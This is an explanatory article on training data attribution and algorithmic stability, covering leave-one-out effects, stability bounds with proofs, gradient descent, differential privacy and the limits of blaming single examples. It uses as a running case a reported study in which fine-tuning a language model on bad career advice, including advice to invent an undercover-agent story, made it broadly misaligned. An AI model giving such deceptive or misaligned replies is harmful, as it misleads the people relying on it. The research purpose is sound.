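# Algorithmic stability and the limits of tracing harmful behaviour to single training examples

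## Tracing a behaviour to training examples by removing them

Training data attribution is the study of how the examples in a model's training set shape what the model does. The most direct method is to remove an example, train again, and compare the two models. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this method to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who worked on regression and called it case deletion. Researchers now apply it, or approximations that need less computation, to language models, partly to find the data behind harmful behaviour. How much they can learn from removing one example depends on how strongly single examples affect the trained model. Learning theorists who study algorithmic stability have proved limits on that effect.

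In a typical case, reported in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specialised dataset) OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Their dataset contained 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's replies to a set of test questions were acceptable. Afterwards, about 45% were misaligned, meaning clearly at odds with human values. Most of the test questions had nothing to do with careers. For example, one asks how to put out a pan of burning oil, and another asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. When a narrow fault spreads into general misbehaviour like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

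In one training example, a customer service worker returning after three years away asks how to explain the gap, and the reply recommends a story about working undercover for an intelligence agency. In another, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced courses, and the reply suggests a free one for beginners. The researchers estimate that the first is among the ten most influential of the 5,900 examples and the second is among the ten least influential. An investigator would want to know whether those estimates are right and whether any single example is responsible for the harm.

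### Learner, loss and behaviour measure

A training example z is one item that a model learns from. In the career-advice case, it is a user's question and the reply the model should imitate. The training set S = {z₁, …, zₙ} contains n examples.

The loss ℓ(θ, z) is a number for how badly a model with parameters θ, its adjustable weights, does on the example z. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reply, so a low loss means that the model finds the reply likely. The empirical loss is the average over the training set:

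L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

Training adjusts the parameters to make this average small. Many training procedures also penalise complex solutions, which is called regularisation. A common version adds the squared size of the parameters, so that training minimises L(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ keeps the parameters closer to zero and reduces how far the data can move them. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, include the penalty in ℓ itself instead of adding it separately. Neural networks are often trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and has much the same effect. Paulo and colleagues set weight decay to 0.01.

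The learner, A, is the whole training procedure, which takes a training set S and returns a model, A(S). It includes everything that stays fixed when the data change: the architecture, the optimiser, the number of passes over the data, the value of λ and the starting weights. In the career-advice case, the starting weights came from a model that had already learned from a far larger body of text, and removing a career example doesn't change that text. If something in it made the model easy to corrupt, removing any of the 5,900 career examples would not reveal it.

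The behaviour measure, m, assigns each model a number representing the behaviour under study. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of 44 prompts, had a second language model score every reply from 0 to 9, and used the share of replies that scored below 3 as their measure. Others use the loss on a single test point, or the log-probability of one harmful reply. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure a "measurement function" and leaves the choice of function open.

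The choice of measure determines how small an effect an investigator could detect. If the rise of roughly 40 percentage points in misaligned replies were divided equally among the 5,900 examples, each would account for about 0.007 of a point. A single reply out of 440 changes the share by 0.23 of a point, over thirty times as much. This is only a rough comparison, because the effects of individual examples may not add up to the total. A log-probability registers much smaller changes than a share of replies, but it can change without any actual reply becoming better or worse.

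### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect of an example z is the change in the behaviour measure when the investigator removes z and retrains:

Δ(z) = m(A(S∖z)) − m(A(S))

Here S∖z is the training set without z. The effect is always m without the example minus m with it. If m is the rate of misaligned replies, a negative effect means that removing the example lowered the rate, so the example had been contributing to the behaviour. If m is the loss on a correct answer, a positive effect means that removing the example made the model worse at that answer, so the example had been helping.

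Papers differ in the order of subtraction. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the order given here, as do Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, take the value with the example minus the value without it. But they measure accuracy rather than loss, so a helpful example gets a positive score in all three papers. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check both the order of subtraction and whether a high value of the measure is good or bad.

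In a toy regression, the learner fits a line through the origin, y = θx, by minimising the average squared error. The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². Four training points lie on the line y = 2x, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth is an outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. With all five points, the slope is 66/55 = 1.2, and the behaviour measure, the prediction at x = 10, is 12. Without the outlier, the slope is 2 and the prediction is 20, so the outlier's leave-one-out effect is +8. Without the point at x = 1, the slope is 64/54 and the prediction is 11.85, an effect of −0.15. The outlier's effect is over fifty times as large as the ordinary point's, and five retrainings, each leaving out a different point, are enough to find it.

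Group removal extends the definition from one example to a chosen set G. The investigator removes all of G at once, retrains once, and computes m(A(S∖G)) − m(A(S)). This effect must be measured separately because it can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each example alone.

### Why removal is the reference standard

Koh and Liang treat attribution as a counterfactual question, asking how a model's predictions would change if it had been trained without a given example. One can answer this directly by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the predictions. This method requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss or the type of model, and it does not depend on anyone's judgement of which examples look responsible.

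A training example's resemblance to a query is a poor guide to its influence on the model's reply. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compressed attribution method of the same name, compares two ways of retrieving training examples for OLMo 3 7B. One picks examples whose internal representations resemble the query's, and the other, an older method called LoGRA, uses gradients. A judge model rated the examples chosen by resemblance as more relevant, 2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale. But when the researchers trained the model for one further step on the retrieved examples, those chosen by resemblance raised the probability of the target reply much less, scoring 0.144 against 0.546. This test adds training on the examples instead of removing them, so it is only a proxy for the leave-one-out effect, but the gap is large.

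Methods that need less computation therefore have to be checked against removal. The main ones are influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients and curvature without retraining. Koh and Liang tested theirs on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. For language models the agreement is weaker. The *LoRIF* experiments used GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, and only 1,024 training sequences. Across 487 test passages, LoRIF's ranking of the removed examples had an average correlation of about 0.40 with the ranking from real retraining, and LoGRA's about 0.36, where 1 means identical order.

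That comparison covered just 50 removed examples but took 2,550 training runs. Runs can differ even on the same data, so the researchers used 50 random seeds, and for each seed they trained one model on the full data and 50 on reduced data.

Measuring every example's effect takes n + 1 trainings, one on the full set and one per removal. In the career-advice case that means 5,901 fine-tuning runs. Paulo and colleagues repeated each of their own removal experiments 12 times with different initial weights and data orders, and doing the same here would take more than 70,000 runs. They did not attempt it, and they say they lack the true effect of any given example. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, call even checking an attribution directly by retraining computationally prohibitive for full training runs of large models. Hammoudeh and Lowd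 point out that an investigator who keeps all n + 1 models can reuse them for a new behaviour measure, and then only has to evaluate them. Researchers mostly check their methods on a handful of examples and trust the estimates for the rest.

### Finding a cause, choosing deletions, assigning responsibility

People want attribution for different purposes, and a score that serves one can fail another.

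An investigator looking for a cause wants to know whether the behaviour would have been absent, or clearly weaker, without a given training example. Answering this requires knowing the size of the leave-one-out effect. A ranking of examples is not enough, because some example always ranks first, even when all the effects are negligible. This question usually arises in debugging, which *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) identifies as the key use of attribution, with model developers as the main audience.

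Someone choosing what to delete has a more practical aim, which is a training set that yields a better model. They need to know how removing a group of examples affects the harmful behaviour and the model's other abilities, but not what each example did. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of career examples with the highest estimated influence, misaligned replies fell from 45% to about 40%. That is useful to know even though it doesn't show that any single example was responsible. They also trained a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice. A safety classifier told the bad examples from the good almost perfectly, far better than the influence estimates did, yet deleting by influence left the model slightly less misaligned than deleting by the classifier. Spotting bad examples and choosing the best deletions are evidently different skills, though the difference in misalignment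 was small in this experiment.

Assigning responsibility raises questions that retraining cannot settle. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes schemes that would pay data providers according to attribution scores, including compensation for copyright, and warns that providers could manipulate these schemes. Any such scheme needs a rule for turning effects into shares or credits. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each example a share by averaging its contribution over training subsets of every size. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, instead study a rule that either credits a work or does not. A system must credit any work on which its output significantly depends, and if it leaves a work uncredited, its outputs must be distributed nearly as they would be without that work. Their results concern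 documents that a model consults while answering, though earlier work applied the rule to training data.

Even an exact measurement of an example's effect would not settle who is to blame. A person whose harmless text happened to push a model towards bad behaviour may have contributed a great deal to that behaviour without doing anything wrong. On payment, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that attribution scores alone "do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation".

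### Good learners and single examples

If a learner generalises well, its behaviour is less likely to depend on a single training example. A learner generalises when its models do about as well on new examples as on the ones they trained on. If a result depended on one example, it would depend on whether that example happened to be in the training set, and there would be less reason to expect the model to do as well on new examples. Learning theory makes part of this precise. Stable learners, as Wu and colleagues note, are insensitive to the removal of any one training point, and they have provable bounds on how badly they can generalise.

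A good learner tends not to depend much on any single training example, so removing one and retraining may reveal little. The career-advice model gives some reason for pessimism. Removing a random 20% of its training set, 1,180 of 5,900 examples, barely changed the share of misaligned replies, even though fine-tuning on the full set had raised that share from a low level to nearly half.

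## Why removing one example barely changes a stable learner

The study of stability began with the practical problem of estimating a classifier's test error from a small dataset. A researcher can remove each example in turn, retrain, and test the new model on the removed example. The share of failures is the leave-one-out estimate. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied rules that classify a point from its k nearest training examples. They proved that for these rules the average squared gap between the estimate and the true error is at most a constant divided by n, the number of examples.

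Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, showed that the estimate is reliable if dropping one example rarely changes a prediction. For any learner that ignores the order of its examples, the average squared gap between the estimate and the true error rate is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that dropping one example changes the prediction on a new point.

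That condition is hard to meet. Suppose two very different models have almost the same error. A learner that picks whichever has the lower error on its training data may switch from one to the other when a single example changes. The switch changes many of its individual answers but barely affects its overall error. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, therefore introduced a weaker condition that concerns only the overall error. They also thought it "far from obvious" that anything useful could be proved about the stronger condition for backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients when training neural networks.

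### Four definitions of stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, brought these ideas together in four definitions. Each one limits by a number β how much the loss changes when the learner loses one example, zᵢ. The training set S holds n examples drawn independently from one source, and z′ is a new test point from the same source. (Bousquet and Elisseeff write m for the number of examples, but m already stands for the behaviour measure.)

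| Stability | Condition, for every position i | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | mean of │ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S∖zᵢ), z′)│ ≤ β | training sets and test points |
| Pointwise hypothesis | mean of │ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S∖zᵢ), zᵢ)│ ≤ β | training sets |
| Error | │mean of ℓ(A(S), z′) − mean of ℓ(A(S∖zᵢ), z′)│ ≤ β, for every S | test points |
| Uniform | │ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S∖zᵢ), z′)│ ≤ β, for every S and every z′ | nothing |

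Uniform stability implies the other three, because a limit that holds at every point also holds for any average. Hypothesis stability implies only a weaker form of error stability, in which the overall error changes little on average over training sets. Bousquet and Elisseeff state the implication without this qualification, but their definition of error stability requires the limit to hold for every training set, while hypothesis stability limits only an average over training sets.

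Error stability averages the changes in loss before taking the absolute value, so increases and decreases can cancel. If removing an example raises the loss by 0.3 on half of the test points and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the overall error doesn't change, but the average absolute change, which hypothesis stability measures, is 0.3.

Pointwise hypothesis stability is the only one of the four that specifically measures the change in loss on the removed example. Consider a learner that stores every training answer in a table and gives a fixed default answer to any other question. If test questions never exactly repeat training questions, removing an example doesn't change the learner's answers to them, so it has perfect hypothesis stability. But its loss on the removed question can rise from zero to the maximum, so its pointwise hypothesis stability is poor.

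Uniform stability is the most informative for investigating a particular harmful reply. Suppose the prompts that trigger the reply make up one in 10,000 test points. Removing an example could raise the loss on each of those prompts by 1 but raise the average loss by only 0.0001. Hypothesis and error stability would allow that change, but uniform stability with a small β would rule it out.

Uniform stability is a strict condition that few learners meet. Even nearest-neighbour rules, which have good hypothesis stability, have no useful uniform stability. The choice of loss matters too. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, changing a single predicted label can change the loss by 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that uniform stability for such a loss can only be 0 or 1, and that 0 would mean the learner returns the same classifier whatever the data. They therefore study classifiers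 that output a real number, with losses that vary smoothly with that number.

### The bound for regularised learners

Regularised learners do meet the strict condition. Bousquet and Elisseeff's Theorem 22 covers models whose prediction is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features computed from the input x and θ holds the weights. (They state it for a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions that can be written in this form, possibly with infinitely many features.) Besides n and the strength λ of the penalty λ‖θ‖², the bound depends on two quantities:

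- σ is the steepness of the loss: if the prediction changes by some amount, the loss changes by at most σ times that amount.
- κ is the greatest length of any feature list φ(x), so a change of weights d alters any prediction by at most κ‖d‖.

The loss must also be convex in the prediction, which means that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Under these conditions the learner has uniform stability with

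β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn)

**The two minimisers.** Let z = (x, y) be the removed example, and let L₀(θ) be the sum of the losses on all the other examples, divided by n. Training on the full set gives the weights u that minimise

F(θ) = L₀(θ) + ℓ(θ, z)/n + λ‖θ‖²

Training without z gives the weights v that minimise

F₀(θ) = L₀(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

The proof has to show that d = v − u is short.

**The convexity inequality.** Move a fraction t of the way from u towards v, and the same fraction from v towards u. Because L₀ is convex,

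L₀(u + td) − L₀(u) ≤ t[L₀(v) − L₀(u)]

L₀(v − td) − L₀(v) ≤ t[L₀(u) − L₀(v)]

The right-hand sides cancel when added, which leaves

L₀(u + td) + L₀(v − td) ≤ L₀(u) + L₀(v)

In other words, moving both sets of weights towards each other can't increase their combined loss on the remaining examples.

**The distance between them.** Since u minimises F and v minimises F₀, neither can improve by moving:

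F(u) + F₀(v) ≤ F(u + td) + F₀(v − td)

Writing out F and F₀ and applying the convexity inequality removes every L₀ term:

λ[‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u + td‖² − ‖v − td‖²] ≤ [ℓ(u + td, z) − ℓ(u, z)]/n

Expanding the squares turns the left side into 2λt(1 − t)‖d‖². On the right, the weights move by td, so the prediction on x moves by at most κt‖d‖ and the loss by at most σκt‖d‖. Hence

2λt(1 − t)‖d‖² ≤ σκt‖d‖/n

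If d is zero there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, dividing by t‖d‖ and letting t shrink to zero gives

‖d‖ ≤ σκ / (2λn)

The two models' predictions at any test point z′ differ by at most κ‖d‖, so their losses differ by at most σκ‖d‖. Substituting the limit on ‖d‖ gives σ²κ²/(2λn), which completes the proof.

The solution behaves like a weight on a spring. A single example pulls on it with a force of at most σκ/n, and the penalty resists with stiffness 2λ, so removing the example moves the solution less when there is more data or λ is larger. The argument doesn't depend on what the removed example contains or where the data came from, so the bound holds even for a mislabelled or malicious example, as long as σ and κ still apply to it.

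The theorem's reduced objective F₀ sums n − 1 losses but still divides by n, whereas a learner retraining on n − 1 examples would normally divide by n − 1 and keep λ the same. Dividing by n − 1 gives the remaining examples a combined extra weight of 1/n, which can affect the solution as much as the removed example did. Repeating the proof with the retraining objective gives a bound of σ²κ²/(λn), twice the published one.

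### What the bound amounts to in numbers

The training loss needs a slightly different bound from the loss at a test point, because removing an example also removes one term from the average. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M. The n − 1 examples that remain each change their loss by at most β, and together they contribute at most β to the change in the average. The removed example's own term was at most M/n. The empirical loss therefore changes by at most

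β + M/n

Bousquet and Elisseeff divide the reduced sum by n here as well, but dividing by n − 1 gives the same limit.

If σ = κ = M = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, then β is at most 1/(2 × 0.01 × 100,000) = 0.0005. The removed term adds at most 0.00001, so the empirical loss changes by at most 0.00051 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter form of retraining, where λ stays fixed and the sum is divided by n − 1, β is at most 0.001.

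If λ falls tenfold to 0.001, β rises tenfold to 0.005 and the total rises to 0.00501. Another tenfold cut in λ raises β to 0.05. At λ = 1/n, the bound is 0.5 however many examples there are, so a large dataset alone does not make a learner stable in this sense. With no penalty, the learner has no guarantee.

A penalty also has a cost, as the five-point regression with an outlier shows. Without a penalty, the outlier's effect on the prediction at x = 10 was +8. Adding λθ² to the average squared error with λ = 11 makes the slope 66/(55 + 55) = 0.6 on all five points and 60/(30 + 44) = 0.81 without the outlier. The predictions are now 6 and 8.1, so the effect has shrunk to +2.1. But the four good points lie on a line that predicts 20, and both penalised models miss it badly. (Theorem 22 covers squared error only when predictions and targets stay within fixed limits, since its slope otherwise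 grows without end.)

The theorem also doesn't apply to most modern models. A neural network's prediction is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so its loss is generally not convex in its weights and the convexity inequality fails. The weight decay of 0.01 in the career-advice experiment therefore can't be used as λ in the formula. The theorem does apply to a regularised linear classifier trained on a network's frozen internal representations.

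### Why a small β was worth proving

Learning theorists wanted a small β because it limits the gap between training error and test error. A training example and a fresh test point come from the same source and differ only in that the learner trained on one of them. The average gap between test loss and training loss is therefore the average change in loss on a point when a fresh example replaces it in the training set. This swap is one removal and one addition, so the average gap is at most 2β, or 0.001 in the example above. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, attributes the importance of the 2002 result to its reliance on stability alone. Earlier guarantees usually needed a measure of how complex the available models were.

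For one particular training set, rather than the average one, the guarantee is much weaker. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that, with probability at least 1 − p,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M)·√(ln(1/p)/(2n))

With p = 0.05 and the same numbers as before, the margin is about 0.78, which is nearly useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Raising λ to 0.1 reduces the margin to about 0.08. The guarantee is informative only when λ is much larger than 1/√n, which is about 0.003 for 100,000 examples. A learner can therefore have a tight limit on the effect of each example and still lack a good guarantee about its test error.

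Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that a learner that is stable in their sense has to accept a significant number of training errors, because one that only minimises training loss can fit individual examples too closely to be stable.

### Gradient descent

Theorem 22 assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. In practice, training usually runs stochastic gradient descent for a limited number of steps, each moving the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on one example or a small batch. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, showed that taking few enough small steps can make a learner stable even without a regularization penalty.

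They compare two training sets that differ in one example, so they measure the effect of a swap instead of a removal. They also average over the random choices made during training. Their bounds depend on the size of each step, αₖ at step k, on the number of steps T, and on two properties of the loss. One is the greatest length of its gradient, G. The other is its smoothness, s, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. (Hardt and colleagues write L and β for G and s.)

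Their proof follows two training runs that start from the same weights and visit the examples in the same order. Most steps use an example that both sets share. If the loss is convex and αₖ is at most 2/s, such a step never pushes the two models further apart. With probability 1/n, a step falls on the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2Gαₖ. Adding up the steps and converting distance into loss gives the convex bound:

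change in loss ≤ (2G²/n)·(α₁ + … + α_T)

If each step uses one example and the step size stays at α, a full pass over the data takes n steps and adds 2G²α to the bound. With G = 1 and α = 0.01, that is 0.02 per pass, or 0.2 after ten passes. The bound grows with longer training because there are more chances for the differing example to move the two models further apart. More data does not lower the bound unless the steps become smaller or the passes fewer.

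Adding a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss stops this growth because, with suitably small steps, every shared step draws the two models closer together. The bound becomes G²/(λn), however long training lasts. It depends on λ and n in the same way as Theorem 22's bound, but G now has to include the gradient of the penalty.

Neural networks need the non-convex result. A shared step can now increase the distance between the two models, by a factor of up to 1 + sαₖ. Hardt and colleagues get around this by noting that training usually runs for a while before it meets the differing example. If the step size has shrunk enough by then, later steps can't magnify the difference very much. For a loss between 0 and 1 and steps no larger than c/k, where c is a constant, they obtain

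change in loss ≤ [(1 + 1/(sc))/(n − 1)] · (2cG²)^(1/(sc + 1)) · T^(sc/(sc + 1))

Without the constants, the bound is T^(1 − 1/(sc + 1))/n. It grows slowly with the number of steps T if sc is small. If sc is large, the exponent is close to 1 and the bound is roughly T/n, the number of passes over the data.

With n = 100,000, G = c = 1 and three passes of single-example steps, the bound is about 0.015 when s = 1. When s = 100, it is about 2.7, which is uninformative because a loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1. The requirement on step sizes loosens the bound further for large networks. A learner that keeps the same step size α throughout training needs c to be at least αT. With α = 0.001, c must be at least 10 after 10,000 steps, and this minimum rises with further training. Large networks train for many steps, with step sizes that fall far more slowly than a small c would require,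 and their loss surfaces can curve sharply.

An upper limit above the largest possible change is uninformative, so a large network could still be stable and change very little when one example is removed. Weight decay and gradient clipping, both common practices, should help. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay offsets part of s, and that gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, limits G. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) studies the same question for gradient descent with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one. The effect of removing an example still needs to be measured in the network concerned.

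### Differential privacy

Developers who want a guarantee for a large network can build stability into its training. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. A randomised learner A has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set E of possible models,

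P[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The same inequality must hold with S and S′ swapped. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ allows a small additional difference.

Differential privacy is a form of stability that limits how much removing one example can change the whole distribution of trained models, whereas uniform stability limits the change in the loss. The limit therefore extends to anything computed from the model, including the chance that it gives a harmful reply to some prompt. The guarantee does not require convexity because it comes from changes to the training procedure. At each step, the learner clips every example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise to the combined gradient, which partly hides any one example's contribution.

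Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, from scratch. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments the model reads. Two training sets count as neighbours if one has a blank record where the other has a sequence, which is close to leaving out one example.

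An ε of 2 still permits a substantial effect. Since e² is about 7.4, one sequence could raise the probability of an event from 1% to 7.4%. For more common events, the reverse inequality sets the limit, because the probability that the event does not occur can't fall by more than a factor of 7.4. Together, the two inequalities would allow a rise from about 12% to 88%. These are worst-case limits, and a typical sequence among billions probably has a far smaller effect.

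The guarantee does rule out some explanations of harmful behaviour. Suppose that training such a model and sampling one reply to a given prompt produces a harmful answer 30% of the time. If any one sequence were left out of training, the chance would still be at least about 4% (30 divided by 7.4), so no single sequence could be the only reason the behaviour occurs.

The guarantee applies to individual sequences, so it is weaker for a document or fact that appears in several. When preparing the data, Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records. Each additional sequence multiplies the permitted factor by 7.4. For a document that appears in seven sequences, the factor is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, which offers no practical protection.

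*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, says informally that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. The claim about facts in only one sequence is stronger than ε = 2 alone supports, because a single sequence could still have a large effect in the worst case.

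Tests of memorisation fit this distinction between single and repeated sequences. Google's team prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on a similar recipe without differential privacy. They could not inspect VaultGemma's training data, so the Pile counts are only a guide to how often each passage appeared there. Their result is compatible with the formal guarantee, which allows much larger effects for repeated text.

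The added stability came with weaker performance. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size trained without differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in longer answers, with VaultGemma averaging 39.5% factual accuracy on science questions, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. Still, a model that can learn little from any one sequence will probably struggle with facts that appear in only a few sequences.

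## What the stability bound does and does not say about attribution scores

A stability bound limits how much the loss can change, but an investigator wants to know how much a behaviour can change. For some measures of behaviour, a limit can be derived from the stability bound in one line, but for others, such as whether the model refuses or complies, the bound can't rule out a switch when the model is near the threshold between the two.

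### From loss to behaviour

Uniform stability holds at every test point, including any that pairs a prompt that triggers the harm with the harmful reply as the "correct" answer. Removing one training example therefore changes the log-probability of that reply by at most β.

For the penalised learner with 100,000 examples, β was at most 0.001 under ordinary retraining. If the harmful reply is a single token, removing one example can change its probability by a factor of at most e^0.001, or about 0.1%. A probability of 30% would stay between 29.97% and 30.03%.

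Most replies are longer than one token. The loss on a reply of T tokens is the sum of the losses on each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each of these losses can change by up to β, and they can all change in the same direction, so the limit for the whole reply is Tβ. With β = 0.001, the limit for 200 tokens is 0.2, so the reply's probability can change by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. For 2,000 tokens the factor is about 7.4. Using the average loss per token keeps the limit at β, but then a small change in the average can correspond to a large change in the reply's probability.

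The same limit applies to the rate of harmful replies. The chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all possible harmful replies. If no reply exceeds 200 tokens, none of these probabilities can change by more than a factor of 1.22, so their sum can't either. Removing one training example could lower a rate of 45%, like that of the career-advice model, to no less than about 37%.

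If training sums the token losses within each example instead of averaging them, a 200-token example can affect the weights up to 200 times as much as a single token, and β has to be that much larger. Theorem 22 doesn't cover neural networks, so for a language model these figures only illustrate how a bound would carry over if someone had one.

### Borderline outputs

Some measures of behaviour have only two values, such as whether a model refuses or complies, or whether a judge labels its reply harmful or harmless. Uniform stability for a yes-or-no loss can only be 0 or 1, so it gives no useful limit. Suppose a chatbot always picks the most likely next token, and for the first word of its reply to some prompt it assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.4001 and "Sure" 0.4000. Removing one training example could reverse that order, and the rest of the reply would follow from the new first word.

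Bousquet and Elisseeff address this by softening the loss. Their classifier outputs a real number whose sign gives the label. The softened loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a label that is right by a margin of at least γ, and it falls linearly in between. If removing one training example changes the classifier's output by at most b, the softened loss changes by at most b/γ. With b = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the loss changes by at most 0.01. However, the softened loss also penalises correct answers close to the threshold, so it no longer counts only errors.

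With a stable learner, removing one training example won't flip an output far from the threshold. If one removal changes the output by at most 0.001, an output 0.1 away from the threshold can flip only after about 100 removals. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for small sets of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. They used logistic regression with a squared penalty, which is a stable learner. For film reviews represented by their words, they found such a set for 78% of the test reviews, and retraining confirmed nearly all of the flips. These sets averaged 151 examples, and the averages across all their datasets and features ranged from 134 to 569. The search doesn't guarantee the smallest set, so fewer removals might sometimes be enough.

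In one case, the classifier had labelled a favourable film review as negative. According to the search, removing a single training example would have corrected the label. That example was a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs but otherwise had little in common with the misclassified one. Yang and colleagues suggest that a person affected by a decision could use such a finding to contest it. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) argues that a fair decision about one person should not depend on whether some other person was in the training data.

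If removing one training example turns a harmful reply into a refusal, that is only weak evidence that the example was unusually influential. The output may have been borderline, and removing any of a thousand other examples might have done the same. The change in the log-probability of the harmful reply is a better guide to how much the example contributed.

### How far apart two scores can be

Stability also limits how much the scores of different examples can differ. Suppose a learner trained on n examples has uniform stability C/n for some constant C, as in Theorem 22, and the behaviour measure m is the average loss on a fixed set of test points. Every leave-one-out effect then lies between −C/n and C/n, so no two effects can differ by more than 2C/n.

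Wu and colleagues give a limit of C/(n − 1), roughly half as large. They start from the difference between two scores, in which the term for the full training set cancels:

Δ(zᵢ) − Δ(zⱼ) = m(A(S∖zᵢ)) − m(A(S∖zⱼ))

The two training sets on the right each have n − 1 examples and differ in one, so getting from one set to the other takes two steps, removing zⱼ and then adding zᵢ. Each step can change the loss by up to C/(n − 1), so the limit should be 2C/(n − 1), but the published proof counts only one step. The missing factor of 2 matters if one example raises the loss by nearly the full amount allowed and another lowers it by as much, which uniform stability permits. It doesn't change the main conclusion that the differences shrink in proportion to 1/n.

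The limit for Shapley values is looser, because they also count contributions to small subsets, where one example can matter more. When a subset has k examples, adding zᵢ instead of zⱼ changes the loss by at most 2C/(k + 1). Averaging this over all sizes from 0 to n − 2 gives a limit on the difference between two Shapley values:

2C · (1 + ln(n − 1)) / (n − 1)

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proved this result with the factor of two in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Wu and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, later restated it without the factor. With n = 10,000, the limit for Shapley values is about ten times the limit for leave-one-out effects. Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023) used the same reasoning to save computation in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*. Since one example can't contribute much to a large subset,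 they concentrated on small ones, and their estimates took as little as a tenth of the usual time.

Wu and colleagues proved similar limits for differentially private learners. Privacy guarantees usually weaken with less data, so the limit for Shapley values again shrinks more slowly as the training set grows. They conclude that the Shapley value has a "better chance" of telling good data from bad.

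The two limits don't support that conclusion because each is an upper limit, and the true differences could be anywhere below it. For example, Shapley values could all be equal while leave-one-out effects differed by the full amount allowed. Proving a gap between two groups of scores requires a lower limit on the larger scores as well as an upper limit on the smaller ones.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for leave-one-out effects on a model's output in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They consider models with fewer parameters than the number of training examples, n, and write B for the length of the vector of true parameters. An example's effect on the model's output for that same example is at least a constant times B²/n, while its effect on the output for an unrelated test point is at most about B/n. Both effects shrink as n grows, but the first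 is larger by a factor of roughly B, which they expect to be large in big models. Effects can therefore be tiny and still differ by a large factor. However, the proof compares extreme cases, and an investigator's harmful prompt will usually fall between an exact copy of a training example and something unrelated.

### A worked example with 10,000 training examples

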